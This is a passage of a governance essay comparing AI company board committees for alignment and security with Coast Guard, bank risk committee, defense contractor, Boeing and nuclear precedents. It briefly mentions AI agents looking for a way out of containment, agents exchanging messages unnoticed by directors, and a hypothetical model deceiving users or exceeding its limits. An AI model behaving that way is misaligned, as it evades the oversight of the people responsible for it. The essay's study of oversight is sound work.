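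Cuéllar attributes this to how the government set up the department. Its leaders knew they would be judged mainly on counterterrorism. The government initially insisted that the merger add no cost, and it created special offices for narcotics enforcement and for privacy but none to protect environmental and safety work.

He also argues that politicians can quietly weaken an agency's work on one task by giving it other tasks. The federal firearms bureau, for example, took on more criminal investigations without a matching increase in staff, and its inspection rate for licensed gun dealers fell from 54.7% in 1969 to 4.8% in 1998. An AI company's managers could reduce scrutiny of alignment in the same way, by bringing the committee more security business without changing its charter.

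Reorganization can also help a neglected task. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted to move the Public Health Service out of the Treasury, where health was a low priority, and into an agency that would support it. By analogy, alignment could benefit from being moved into a larger committee if the chair cared about alignment.

#### Objections to the comparison

The merger can't have caused most of the fall in hours, because much of the fall came before the Coast Guard joined DHS. The attacks had already given the service urgent new work, and it would have faced the same pressure even if it had been an independent agency. An AI company might likewise move staff and money from alignment to security after a major theft, even if separate committees oversaw the two.

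The older missions also recovered, at least in total. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Annual Review of Mission Performance* (2008) shows that hours on missions outside homeland security fell in fiscal year 2002, then rose to about 16% above their pre-attack level by 2006. The office's *Annual Review of the United States Coast Guard's Mission Performance (FY 2011)* (2012) shows that they were still about 10% above that level in 2011, while homeland security hours were 91% above theirs. The older missions' share of all hours fell from 62% to 48%, but the Coast Guard was spending more hours in total. The worked example leaves out this case by fixing the total at 40.

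However, part of the recovery may only reflect a change in record-keeping. The Coast Guard didn't report marine safety hours before 2005, and in 2011 they made up 64,210 of the 328,008 hours outside homeland security. If the pre-attack figure includes no marine safety hours, the combined hours for the other five missions in 2011 were more than a tenth below it.

Hours also don't measure results. The Coast Guard's five-year average for oil spills fell from 14.3 in 2006 to 10.2 in 2011, even though environmental protection received few hours in most of those years. But Cuéllar points out that the Coast Guard judged fishing crews' compliance only on the boats it boarded, so a drop in inspections could hide a rise in illegal fishing. An alignment committee that reviewed fewer models could make the same mistake if it looked only at the share that passed.

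Congress had also foreseen the problem, and the law that created DHS barred the department from substantially reducing the Coast Guard's missions and required the inspector general to review them every year. These protections may have helped the older missions recover, but the Coast Guard's budget also grew, so it is hard to know how much the protections contributed.

The case fits the multitask theory less well than it first seems to, because hours moved toward port security, which is very hard to measure. Nobody can count the attacks that patrols deterred, and the Coast Guard had no risk-based measure of port security until fiscal year 2005. Oil spills are much easier to count. The hours probably moved because another attack would have been a national and political disaster. If committees behave the same way, they will favor the task related to the latest crisis, regardless of which task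 is easier to measure. After the Hugging Face incident, that could be alignment as easily as security.

A more recent episode also suggests that urgency can matter more than measurement. In August 2022 the Coast Guard began moving ships and aircraft from other missions to stop migrants traveling by sea. *Coast Guard* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the shift affected the Coast Guard's ability to do other work, including stopping drug smugglers. The Coast Guard had missed its main drug target every year since 2015, so the migrant operation can't explain all of its difficulties. The operation was meant as a short-notice response to a surge, but it was still going on in November 2025.

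Unlike the Coast Guard, a board committee only supervises other people's work, so it has no ships to divert from one task to another. Its members can read a report on alignment during a security crisis if they find a few extra hours. But five part-time directors have much less spare capacity than an agency with 43,000 employees, and no inspector general publishes their hours.

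## What do bank boards show about separate risk committees?

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress and the Federal Reserve required the board of each large American bank to have a committee devoted solely to risk. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, were free to decide how their boards would oversee risk. The bank rule is the closest legal precedent for the choice between joint and separate committees, and banks have followed it long enough for researchers to study its effects.

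AI companies also share the problem that led Congress to act. *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime* (Wishnick, 2026) explains that a bank's shareholders want it to take more risk than is good for society. They keep the profits from a successful bet, while deposit insurance, other banks and the government share the losses from a disastrous one. An AI company's shareholders would profit from an early release, but most victims of a catastrophe would have no connection to the company.

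### What the law requires

Section 165(h) of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 overhaul of financial regulation, required the Fed to mandate risk committees at publicly traded bank holding companies (corporations that control one or more banks) with at least $10 billion in assets. Each committee had to oversee risk management across the whole company and include someone with experience managing risk at large, complex firms.

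The Fed carried this out in 2014 through Regulation YY. Since a 2019 revision, the rule has applied to companies with at least $50 billion in assets, according to Wishnick. The online eCFR's *Enhanced Prudential Standards (Regulation YY)* lists one set of committee requirements for companies with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets. Both the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) section for these companies and the Code's section for larger ones make risk oversight the committee's "sole and exclusive function".

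An independent director must chair the committee, although the other members may have ties to the company. At least one member must have managed risk at a large, complex financial firm. The committee must meet at least once a quarter and receive reports from the chief risk officer.

The chief risk officer reports to both the risk committee and the chief executive. According to the Fed's explanation in the Federal Register (2014), some commenters on the draft thought that an officer who reported to directors would lose influence with other executives. Others wanted the officer to report only to the committee, so that managers couldn't interfere. The Fed decided that reporting to both would help the board oversee risk and might spread information more widely.

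Commenters also objected to the ban on joint committees. One wanted banks to be able to combine their risk and finance committees, which would have put capital, cash reserves and stress tests under the same directors. Others wanted to divide risk oversight among several committees. The Fed refused because overseeing a complex bank takes "significant knowledge, experience, and time", and it thought a stand-alone committee would allow "appropriate board-level attention to risk management". The Fed thereby adopted the dilution argument as federal policy. It cited common practice among large banks as support. It did not cite evidence that banks with separate committees had come through the crisis better.

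Britain had moved in the same direction. David Walker's 2009 review of bank governance for the government recommended that the largest listed banks and life insurers set up a board risk committee separate from the audit committee.

### Which tasks does the rule keep apart?

Regulation YY gives risk its own board committee, but the same committee oversees bad loans, interest rates and failing computers. When the Fed penalized Citigroup in 2020 and 2024, for example, the problems included neglected information technology, which had contributed to a mistaken payment of $900 million. Wishnick notes that the Fed did not directly blame Citigroup's risk committee but did stress the committee's duties under the regulation.

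By this standard, OpenAI's SSC looks much like a bank's risk committee. It oversees two kinds of risk and does not audit accounts or set executives' pay. A bank regulator would be more likely to object if an AI company gave safety to its audit committee, as many ordinary companies do with cybersecurity. The Fed's reasoning could still support separate committees for alignment and security, since each demands a lot of knowledge and time, but the Fed did not extend it that far. It even lets some foreign banks combine their American risk committee with their global one, according to the eCFR.

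The rule also protects the committee's agenda but not its members' time, because directors on the risk committee may sit on other committees too. If the same five people served on separate security and safety committees at an AI company, each subject would have its own meetings, but the directors would have no more time to prepare for them.

### Do risk committees make banks safer?

A simple comparison of banks with and without risk committees would be misleading, because riskier banks have more reason to form one. Suppose that for every $100 they lend, complex banks lose $6 without a risk committee and $5 with one, while simple banks lose $2 without one. If only the complex banks form committees, banks with committees will lose $5 and banks without them will lose $2. The committees will look harmful even though they cut the complex banks' losses by a sixth. The bias runs the other way when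 cautious boards form committees but would have lent carefully anyway, because the committees then look more effective than they are.

*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem using data on publicly traded American banks from 2003 to 2018. The share of banks with a risk committee rose from 5% to 71% over that period, and from 20% to over 90% among banks with more than $10 billion in assets. In 2006, before the crisis and the law, banks with committees were larger and more complex than those without, and had less capital to absorb losses. We would expect this if boards formed committees because their banks had more risk to watch.

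The first test was whether large banks with risk committees fared better in the crisis. Of the 61 banks in the sample that had over $10 billion in assets in 2006, 24 had a risk committee. After allowing for differences such as size, complexity and capital, Stulz and colleagues found no sign that these 24 had steadier share prices, smaller losses on the worst trading days or fewer bad loans. Their return on assets was lower. But the test had only 77 observations from 2007 and 2008, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

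The second test followed large banks over time and compared what happened after a bank formed a committee with what happened at other banks in the same years. This controls for differences between banks that don't change over time, such as a cautious culture. Stulz and colleagues treated committees formed before 2010 as voluntary and later ones as a response to the law.

| When the bank formed its committee | Changes linked to having a committee | Changes linked to more risk expertise on the committee |
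|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | Milder losses on the worst trading days, but a more volatile share price and lower returns | Fewer bad loans and a better return for the risk taken |
| 2010 or later | No significant change | Higher loan losses and higher profits |

Banks that the law forced to form a risk committee did not become safer. An earlier study by Balasubramanyan, Daniel, Haubrich and Naveen (2024), which compared banks near the $10 billion threshold, also found that the requirement didn't reduce risk. These results are directly relevant to joint committees because Stulz and colleagues did not count a combined risk-and-audit committee as a risk committee. Some of the banks counted as having no risk committee therefore had directors who oversaw risk alongside other work, and moving risk oversight into its own committee made no measurable difference.

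Banks with voluntary committees had fewer bad loans when more of the committee's members were risk experts. Going from no experts to half the members was associated with a fall in bad loans equal to 0.25% of a bank's assets, which is large compared with the 2006 average of 0.5% at banks with committees. The definition of an expert was loose, since an MBA was enough to qualify. The experts also may not have caused the improvement, because a board that recruits them without being required to is probably careful in other ways. When a board formed its committee is imperfect evidence of why it did so, since some boards that acted after 2010 might have formed one anyway.

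Stulz and colleagues also question whether lower risk is the right test. A board that trusts its risk figures may reasonably decide to take more risk, and shareholders may be better off. This is less reassuring at an AI company, where a well-run safety committee could make the other directors confident enough to approve faster releases, which might increase the overall risk of catastrophe.

### The chief risk officer

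The evidence for strong risk managers is better than the evidence for risk committees. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) scored American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management, based on measures such as the chief risk officer's pay and how often the risk committee met. Banks with higher scores had smaller losses on their worst trading days, fewer bad loans and higher returns. The score combines the officer's standing with the committee's activity, so it can't isolate the committee's own effect.

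Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) looked separately at risk committees and at whom the chief risk officer reported to. They found no evidence that banks with risk committees had better stock returns during the financial crisis. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did better than those whose officer reported to the chief executive. Careful banks may be more likely to choose that reporting line, but it's plausible that the reporting line itself helped, because directors can't act on a warning that the chief executive has kept from them.

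An AI company could copy this arrangement without changing its committees. Its heads of security and alignment could each report to both the chief executive and the committee, and have the right to meet the directors alone. Separate reports from the two heads would be particularly useful to a joint committee, because a single executive in charge of both subjects could decide which one the directors heard about.

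### How risk committees spend their time

In 2017, Stulz and colleagues also interviewed 19 risk committee chairs, 14 of them at banks, for an average of over two hours each. Several explained why their boards had wanted a separate committee. One said that adding risk was "just too much on the audit committee." Another compared the risk committee to looking through the windshield and the audit committee to looking in the rearview mirror. None of the 19 said they would move risk back to the audit committee if the law allowed it, though people who chair a committee are unlikely to say it is unnecessary.

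Although these committees had a single function, they were not free to choose their own agenda. The chairs estimated that regulatory business, such as preparing for and responding to inspections, took up 54% of meeting time on average. Paperwork about risk oversight can therefore reduce the time a committee has for the oversight itself. Stulz and colleagues conclude that regulatory business limited the committees' other oversight, but the interviews are less clear about how much. Two AI models were used to classify the transcripts. Among chairs who addressed the question, the share with enough time for new issues was 38% under one model's classifications and 75% under the other's.

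The chairs said their committees rarely disagreed with managers about risk policy, with an average answer of 1.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5. Stulz and colleagues see the committees as active monitors because the chairs dealt with the chief risk officer without going through the chief executive. That is good evidence that the chairs sought information, but it doesn't show that they were willing to overrule anyone.

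### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had the kind of risk committee the law requires, and it collapsed in March 2023. The bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and bought government bonds that paid slightly more interest than it owed its depositors. When the Fed raised interest rates in 2022, depositors wanted higher rates too, and SVB was stuck with bonds that paid too little.

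The committee had the time and experience to notice. Its members included a former undersecretary of the Treasury and a former managing partner of an accounting firm, and in its last year it met far more often than most risk committees. It also received warnings. According to Wishnick, who draws partly on the Fed's 2023 review of the failure, the bank broke one of its internal limits on interest-rate risk in April 2022. The committee let staff change how the limit worked, which removed the breach from the bank's reports but left the risk in place.

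That same year, it approved managers' decisions to end many of the bank's hedges, contracts that protected against rising interest rates. Ending them improved short-term earnings. About three months before the collapse, it allowed the bank to transfer $294 million to its parent company, according to a later lawsuit by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Rescuing SVB's depositors cost the corporation's insurance fund about $16 billion.

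Wishnick thinks the committee was gambling on behalf of shareholders, who had little more to lose if the bank failed and much to gain if it recovered. SVB's directors may instead have misjudged how far interest rates would rise. In either case, a separate committee with more time would probably have made the same choices, because the problem wasn't that audit work distracted the directors.

The committee may even have complied with Regulation YY, because the rule mostly lists what directors must review and seldom sets goals for them. Banks' own charters are often no clearer about goals. Wishnick read the risk committee charters of the 16 largest banks and found that 10 never mention safety, soundness or financial stability. JPMorgan Chase's charter, by contrast, requires its committee to seek to preserve the "safety and soundness" of the company's insured banks. Wishnick suggests that the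 Fed require every charter to put the bank's soundness first, even when shareholders would prefer otherwise. OpenAI's commitment to California already includes a similar rule.

SVB's altered limit is the most relevant part of its story for AI companies, which set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If a model crosses one, managers may argue that the test was too strict, and sometimes they will be right. A committee could require an outside evaluator to review any change to a threshold that a model has just crossed, and keep the old safeguards in place until the review ends.

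### HSBC's committee for crime and cyber threats

HSBC, a British bank with a large international business, tried a committee for hostile threats alongside its general risk committee. It announced the Financial System Vulnerabilities Committee in January 2013 (HSBC, 2013). The committee's job was to find places where criminals might abuse the bank, and its remit included money laundering, terrorist financing, sanctions and the drug trade. The announcement did not mention cybersecurity.

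HSBC recruited heavily from law enforcement and security. James Comey, a former US deputy attorney general, joined the board and the committee. The five outside advisers included the first head of Britain's Serious Organised Crime Agency, a former White House counterterrorism official and a former Foreign Office security specialist. Rona Fairhead chaired both this committee and the Group Risk Committee, which gave HSBC a simple way to keep each informed about the other's work.

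By 2015 the committee had also taken on cybersecurity. HSBC's *Annual Financial Report* (2016) shows that Lord Evans, a former head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, was by then chairing the committee. It had three directors and six advisers, including a former Indian official who had led national cybersecurity strategy, and met seven times in 2015. It was also about to take over responsibility for overseeing bribery and corruption from another committee.

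Financial crime seems to have remained the committee's main business. HSBC had promised US prosecutors that it would improve its controls, and an outside monitor who checked its progress attended several of the committee's meetings. The bank listed the committee's work under nine headings. One was cybersecurity, another included it, and most of the rest concerned financial crime and compliance. The number of headings is a poor measure of the time spent on each subject, and the bank called cybersecurity a key focus for the following year. But it would be natural for directors to give most attention to the task that an outsider was checking.

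The committee closed at the end of January 2020, after regulators approved the change. HSBC (2020) presented its "demise" as an achievement in a wider effort to simplify governance and make decisions more effectively. HSBC's *Terms of Reference of Group Risk Committee* (2025) tasks the Group Risk Committee with assessing the bank's exposure to "financial crime or system abuse", almost the same wording as in 2013.

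HSBC's explanation suggests that the bank had decided the trouble of a second risk committee outweighed its benefits, but HSBC didn't say that the committee had failed. The bank may have needed to give financial crime special attention for a few years and then been able to treat it as ordinary business. An AI company could likewise create a temporary committee after a serious theft or a loss of control, and set a date for deciding whether to keep it.

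### A technology subcommittee

A bank that wants closer attention to computer security without a second full committee can assign it to a subcommittee of its risk committee. A few directors who understand technology can study the details, while the whole risk committee still hears their conclusions and compares them with other risks. Regulation YY's sole-function rule should allow this, because protecting a bank's systems is part of managing its risks.

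The same structure would let a joint committee at an AI company reserve time for alignment, but only if the committee has enough members. On a two-member committee like Anthropic's, a subcommittee would be one person. A subcommittee also adds a stage at which someone can leave out a warning, and the full committee may stop asking about a subject it has handed over. The risk is greatest when the only people who understand the subject are on the subcommittee.

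### How far does the comparison go?

Bank risk is much easier to measure than the risk from an AI model. Researchers could compare hundreds of banks using share prices, bad loans and capital, and SVB's directors had numerical limits that showed when the bank was in danger. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, and none has an agreed measure of how close it has come to losing control of one. A study like the one by Stulz and colleagues therefore couldn't detect whether separate committees made AI companies somewhat safer.

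Banks also face much closer supervision than AI companies. Examiners inspect them regularly, read risk committee minutes and often talk to the chairs directly. A new committee may have changed little at banks because supervisors were already asking many of the same questions. AI companies have no equivalent examiners, so a good committee could make more difference there. But it would have less help, since no supervisor would provide independent figures or notice if the directors stopped paying attention.

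The banks' pay arrangements are easier to copy or improve on. At all 16 banks Wishnick studied, members of the risk committee received the same mix of cash and stock as other directors, which gave them the same financial reasons to favor shareholders. An AI company could pay the directors on its safety committee entirely in cash. This modest change would remove one reason for them to hope that a dangerous model was safe enough to sell.

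An AI company's safety committee could also lose time to regulation, as bank committees do. The work created by California's lawsuit against OpenAI and the state's reporting rules is often valuable, but it could fill a part-time committee's meetings without anyone discussing a new model's behavior. The committee could leave routine filings to the company's lawyers or the audit committee and ask to see only those that reveal a new danger or a disagreement among staff.

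## What do defense contractors' boards show about secrecy and product safety?

Some American defense contractors have a separate board committee for classified work because directors without a security clearance may not see the details, whereas the Fed wanted banks to have separate risk committees so that directors would have enough time for risk. Directors of these contractors therefore know different amounts about their own company's products, and the same could happen at an AI company that does secret work for the government. Protecting an airplane from spies does not keep it from crashing, so a board that oversees secrecy also needs someone to oversee product safety.

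### How a board excludes its own directors

Under the federal industrial security rule (32 CFR Part 117), a company that handles classified information must list the people who can influence its management or its classified contracts, which would normally include its directors. Its senior manager and the officers responsible for security and for countering insider threats must have clearances. For everyone else on the list, the government can either require a clearance or let the company exclude the person from classified information.

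To exclude a director, the board passes a resolution and sends the government a copy. The resolution states that the director doesn't need classified information, won't have it, and is not in a position to "adversely affect the organization's policies or practices" in carrying out classified contracts. A board can exclude a director from everything classified or only from the higher levels, such as top secret. Similarly, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 95.18 Key personnel* has the board list the excluded directors by name.

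An exclusion therefore limits a director's influence as well as what she can read. A director with the power to stop a dangerous project would have trouble fitting the resolution's description. The word "adversely" leaves some room for such a director, since stopping an unsafe project may be good for the customer. But a board that excludes most of its members leaves oversight of the company's secret work to a few directors and the managers who brief them.

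### Government Security Committees

Contractors with foreign owners face stricter requirements. If a foreign owner could use its power to access classified information or disrupt a classified contract, the government requires an arrangement that limits the owner's influence. The type of arrangement depends largely on how much power the owner has.

| Arrangement | Position of the foreign owner | Effect on the board |
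|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Has too few votes to elect a director and no right to a seat | The board certifies every year that its resolution keeping the owner away from classified information still works |
| Security control agreement | Does not control the company but has a right to a seat | At least one outside director must be a US citizen with a clearance |
| Special security agreement | Effectively controls the company | The owner can have directors on the board, but not a majority |
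| Voting trust or proxy agreement | Gives up its voting rights | US citizens with clearances vote the owner's shares, and all of them join the board |

A contractor with a security control agreement, a special security agreement, a voting trust or a proxy agreement must set up a Government Security Committee, a permanent committee of its board. Its members are normally the outside directors, trustees or proxy holders appointed under the arrangement, along with any executives on the board who have clearances. The outsiders must be US citizens who live in the country and have had no previous involvement with the company, its affiliates or the foreign owner. This independence test is stricter than a stock exchange's, but it is meant to protect the committee from the owner. It doesn't protect the committee from the company's managers, some of whom may be members.

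The committee makes sure the company follows the security rules, investigates violations promptly and reports them to the government. The committee's main adviser is the facility security officer, who runs security day to day and attends committee meetings. Managers choose this officer, but the committee's chair must approve the appointment and any replacement. Government officials meet the committee at least once a year, and the chair sends them an annual report that describes every breach of the rules, including accidental ones.

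These powers are strong, but they are all for protecting secrets, and the rule doesn't require the committee to find out whether the company's products are safe. The other directors can still vote on budgets and strategy, though they may have to approve money for a project without knowing what it is. Under a special security agreement, the owner's representatives keep a direct voice in running the business.

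An AI company could give its safety committee the same say over its head of alignment. The chief executive would then need the committee's agreement to replace someone who had raised unwelcome concerns.

### Lockheed Martin, RTX and Huntington Ingalls

The rule requires a Government Security Committee only where foreign ownership is a concern. Lockheed Martin and RTX, two of the largest American contractors, have created their own committees for classified work. Huntington Ingalls Industries (HII), which builds warships, has a committee for cybersecurity instead.

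Lockheed Martin's *Classified Business and Security Committee Charter* (2026) requires the committee to have at least three independent directors, all with clearances and one of them from the audit committee. It makes the committee responsible for overseeing the strategy, finances and risks of the company's classified business, and the security of people, data and buildings across the company. The committee also considers how AI and other new technologies affect classified programs. Its chair is Heather Wilson, a former secretary of the Air Force.

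Even these directors don't automatically see everything because, according to the charter, some programs have their own access restrictions and few people can obtain access. The company will request access when the committee needs it for its work, but members don't have to maintain continuous access to every program. The committee reports its actions to the full board only as far as classification allows. As a result, some information may stop with managers and some with the committee, without reaching the full board.

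According to Lockheed Martin's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), the governance committee, rather than the classified committee, oversees the company's policies and processes for product safety. The governance committee also recruits directors and oversees ethics, political spending, sustainability and several other subjects. Each committee met three times in 2025. This separation keeps security work from displacing product safety, but the governance committee must still divide its time between product safety and its many other duties.

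It is less clear who oversees the safety of a classified product. The governance committee oversees product safety in general, but the company doesn't require the committee's members to have clearances. The classified committee's charter doesn't mention product safety, although the committee's duty to review risk management on classified programs could cover it. For a time the two committees shared a member, the retired general Joseph Dunford, who was due to leave the board at the 2026 annual meeting. Thomas Falk chairs the governance committee and, as lead director, belongs to every other committee. He could raise one committee's concerns with the other if he had the necessary clearance.

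RTX, which makes missiles and aircraft engines, has written rules for where secrecy and product safety overlap. The *Committee on Governance and Public Policy Charter* (2024) makes the governance committee responsible for product safety, including design, manufacturing, maintenance, complaints and dealings with safety regulators. The *Special Activities Committee Charter* (2025) gives the committee for classified work the task of helping the governance committee oversee the safety of classified products. That committee's members must obtain the security clearances they need.

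The charters also make the Special Activities Committee responsible for the cybersecurity of products and the governance committee responsible for every other aspect of their safety. If a missile's guidance software failed, the directors might not know which committee should investigate until engineers had found out whether an attacker was involved. OpenAI had the same difficulty with its agents before the Hugging Face attack.

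Shared members make this easier. Until March 2026, the chair of each committee also sat on the other, according to RTX's 2026 proxy statement. RTX also encourages directors to attend other committees' meetings, although clearance rules presumably keep some of them out of classified discussions. The governance committee receives a product safety update with incident figures at every meeting, and managers must report certain serious incidents to it immediately. However, RTX's chief executive sits on the Special Activities Committee, which makes it less independent than Lockheed Martin's equivalent.

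HII's committee has a narrower subject and a much longer list of tasks. HII's *Cybersecurity Committee Charter* (2025) lists 20 duties besides running the committee. They include reviewing the security budget, insurance, penetration tests, suppliers' defenses and the response to recent breaches. The charter requires members to be independent but doesn't require them to hold security clearances. The chair, Stephanie O'Sullivan, was formerly the second-ranking official in the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies.

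HII's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) does not list product safety among the duties of any board committee. The full board directly oversees major risks that it hasn't assigned to a committee, which may include product safety. The governance committee may instead be responsible for it, since that committee oversees most sustainability matters and HII's *2026 Sustainability Report* (2026) treats product quality and safety as a main subject. That report describes a four-phase plan to improve quality and a commitment to create a Quality Council. HII's managers therefore have a program for product safety, but it is hard to tell which directors are supposed to check it.

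| Company | Committee for secrets or cybersecurity | Who oversees product safety | Formal link between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | Classified Business and Security Committee | Governance committee | The lead director belongs to every committee |
| RTX | Special Activities Committee | Governance committee | The charters require the two committees to cooperate on classified products |
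| HII | Cybersecurity Committee | No named committee | None stated |

The three companies also assign AI to different committees. Lockheed Martin's classified committee considers AI in secret programs, RTX's governance committee oversees the company's AI strategy, and HII's finance committee oversees the risks of AI. None has a committee devoted to product safety. Charters don't show how directors spend their time, so HII's full board could be examining product safety more closely than either governance committee. But an outsider or a worried employee could find out whom to ask more easily at RTX.

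### Boeing before the crashes

Boeing's board had a committee for classified programs but none for airplane safety. Boeing 737 MAX airplanes crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) attributes the crashes to software that Boeing added to push the airplane's nose down, because the position of the engines tended to push it up. The software relied on a single sensor, and when that sensor failed, the software forced the nose down at the wrong time. Boeing had not explained the software well enough to pilots or regulators.

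Boeing's board had five permanent committees from 2011 to August 2019, according to Morgan Zurn, the Delaware judge in a shareholder suit against the company's directors. They covered audit, finance, pay, governance and "Special Programs", the classified work. No committee's charter mentioned airplane safety, and a director who retired in 2011 said the board had no tools for overseeing it. Zurn's account comes from the shareholders' complaint and the company documents attached to it.

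Boeing's audit committee was responsible for all risk but concentrated on financial risk. It didn't discuss the safety of the 737 MAX between the start of the airplane's development and its grounding in 2019, and it didn't ask managers for a presentation on it. The reporting lines made this worse because the chief engineer, who oversaw product safety, reported only to the chief executive, while the chief compliance officer reported to both the chief executive and the audit committee.

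Boeing's board had plenty of reasons to look more closely at safety. In 2013 regulators grounded the new 787 after a series of battery fires, and investigators later found that Boeing had made unfounded claims about the battery's safety. In 2015 the company agreed to pay a $12 million penalty to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with up to $24 million more if it failed to improve its compliance. Many other aviation companies already had some way for their directors to oversee safety.

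The problem at Boeing was that airplane safety was on no one's agenda, not that classified work distracted the directors from it. Nothing in Zurn's account of the committees indicates that the Special Programs Committee took up time the board would otherwise have spent on the 737 MAX. The audit committee is the better example of dilution, because its broad responsibility for risk could have included safety but in practice meant finance.

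### The ruling and the settlement

The shareholders sued on Boeing's behalf, arguing that the directors' failures had cost the company billions of dollars. Such a claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to pursue it. To take that decision away from the board, the shareholders had to show that most of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability, which under the Caremark standard required showing that those directors had acted in bad faith.

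In September 2021 Zurn let the main claim against the directors go ahead. She found that the shareholders had adequately alleged both that the board had no system for overseeing safety before the first crash and that the directors ignored warning signs between the first crash and the second (The D&O Diary, *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion*, 2021). Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Boeing*, describe the ruling as one of several in which Delaware judges have found that directors might be personally liable after a product safety disaster.

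Zurn dismissed a claim about the departing chief executive's retirement and pay. According to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, she also dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unable to pursue those claims itself.

The court decided only whether the case could continue, not whether the directors had done wrong. The parties settled in November 2021, so the shareholders' evidence was never tested at trial. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, and the directors admitted no wrongdoing. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety or engineering and to create an ombudsman program for employees who raised safety concerns.

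The ruling gives AI companies a good reason to put safety in a committee's charter, but, like the *Marchand* decision, it doesn't require the committee to be separate.

### The Aerospace Safety Committee and the door plug

In August 2019, five months after the second 737 MAX crash, Boeing's board created an Aerospace Safety Committee to oversee safety in the design, manufacture, maintenance and operation of the company's products. Its first chair was Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral who had served on nuclear submarines, where small mistakes can be fatal. He knew the company well after ten years on its board, but the board had gone without a safety committee during that time, and he was one of the directors the shareholders sued.

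In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after takeoff. Nobody died. Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. Boeing factory workers had opened the panel so that others could repair nearby rivets, and the company had no record of its removal. The investigators blamed Boeing for failing to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight.

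An expert panel convened by the FAA published a report on Boeing the following month, more than four years after the Aerospace Safety Committee was created. Congress had ordered the review in 2020 and the panel had been working since early 2023, so most of its evidence came from before the accident. The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture, and found that Boeing's procedures for managing safety confused many employees. It also doubted that the company's reporting channels protected people from retaliation.

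A board committee has limited power over a problem like the missing bolts. Its members see reports that managers write from factory records, and those records contained nothing about the open panel. The directors could have found out only by asking a more general question, such as how often workers removed parts without recording it. An auditor who visited the factory could have answered that, or the workers could have, if they had trusted the company enough to report the practice. An AI company's committee faces the same problem when staff see agents exchanging messages and nobody tells the directors.

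The accident doesn't prove that the committee was useless, because the committee may have prevented other failures that nobody can count. Four years may also be too short to change a company that, by the shareholders' account, had been putting profits ahead of engineering since the late 1990s. But the August 2026 dismissal of the later suit against Boeing's directors suggests that regular reports can protect directors in court well before the company's products become safe.

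Boeing's experience suggests that a company that makes dangerous products is badly run if its board has no regular way to discuss their safety. Creating a committee for this is a sensible remedy, but a committee can't make up for missing records or frightened employees.

### Would cleared directors help an AI company's board?

An AI company that took on classified work might create a small group of directors with clearances. If government scientists tested a model's ability to help make biological weapons and classified the results, a board with no cleared directors would have to rely on what a few managers could tell it. Two directors with clearances could read the results and challenge the managers' interpretation, so the board as a whole would be better informed.

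The group would limit what the board sees if the company started moving ordinary safety information into its classified program. A model running on a classified government network might deceive its users or exceed its limits, and the incident report might be classified. The directors best able to understand the incident could be alignment specialists without clearances. The cleared directors might come mostly from the military and intelligence agencies, and they might treat the incident as a breach to contain and miss the sign that the same model could misbehave for ordinary customers.

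The exclusion rule would be a particular problem for a committee as powerful as OpenAI's SSC, which can halt a model's release. If a classified contract depended on that model, every committee member could affect how the company carried out the contract, so the government might refuse to let the company exclude them and require them all to get clearances. Members would stay equally informed, but the government, as the company's customer, would gain influence over who could serve. Clearances normally go only to US citizens, so the company might also lose some of the best alignment researchers as candidates.

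Excluding the alignment specialists would avoid this but could be worse, because they would lose any say over a model's classified use, which might be one of its most dangerous. The company could reduce the damage by making sure at least one alignment specialist on the committee had a clearance. Another partial remedy is to follow RTX's charters, which keep the ordinary safety committee in charge and require the cleared directors to assist it.

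Most of an AI company's secrets, however, are trade secrets such as training methods, unreleased models and internal test results, and no clearance law stops the company from sharing them with its whole board. Need-to-know rules may be sensible for employees, but a company that used them to withhold information from some directors would be choosing a limit on oversight that the law imposes on defense contractors. Even for classified work, cleared directors could ask the government to approve a short unclassified warning that a serious safety problem remained unsolved. The other directors could then refuse to expand the model's use until someone with the right clearance and enough knowledge of alignment had investigated.

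## What do utility boards and nuclear rules show about combining safety and security?

Nuclear plant operators must guard against both accidents and attackers, because either could release radioactive material. Their guards, gates and locks surround the same equipment that safety staff must reach and repair, whereas clearance rules at a defense contractor mostly control who can read about a product. This makes nuclear power the closest comparison for an AI company, whose models could do serious harm through their own behavior or if stolen.

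Some measures help with both safety and security. Slides from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) give the example of a reactor's containment structure, which holds in radioactive material after an accident and shields the reactor from a terrorist assault. Other measures help with one and hurt the other. A barrier that delays intruders can also delay workers responding to an emergency or escaping from it.

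Some of these conflicts arise because security measures are added after a site has been designed. Companies built the existing American reactors without considering security in the initial design, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2026), which licenses them. They had to fit barriers into finished plants, whereas the designers of a new reactor can plan escape routes and barriers together. An AI company would likewise find it easier to include a secure workspace for outside evaluators in the design of a data center than to add one after security restrictions are in place.

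The comparison between nuclear plants and AI companies has limits. Unlike a reactor, an AI agent can look for a way out of its containment, as OpenAI's agents did, so an AI company is more likely than a nuclear plant to face an event that is both an accident and an attack. Engineers also understand reactors much better than anyone understands advanced AI models, so they can predict the side effects of a change to a reactor more reliably.

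### What must a plant do before it changes something?

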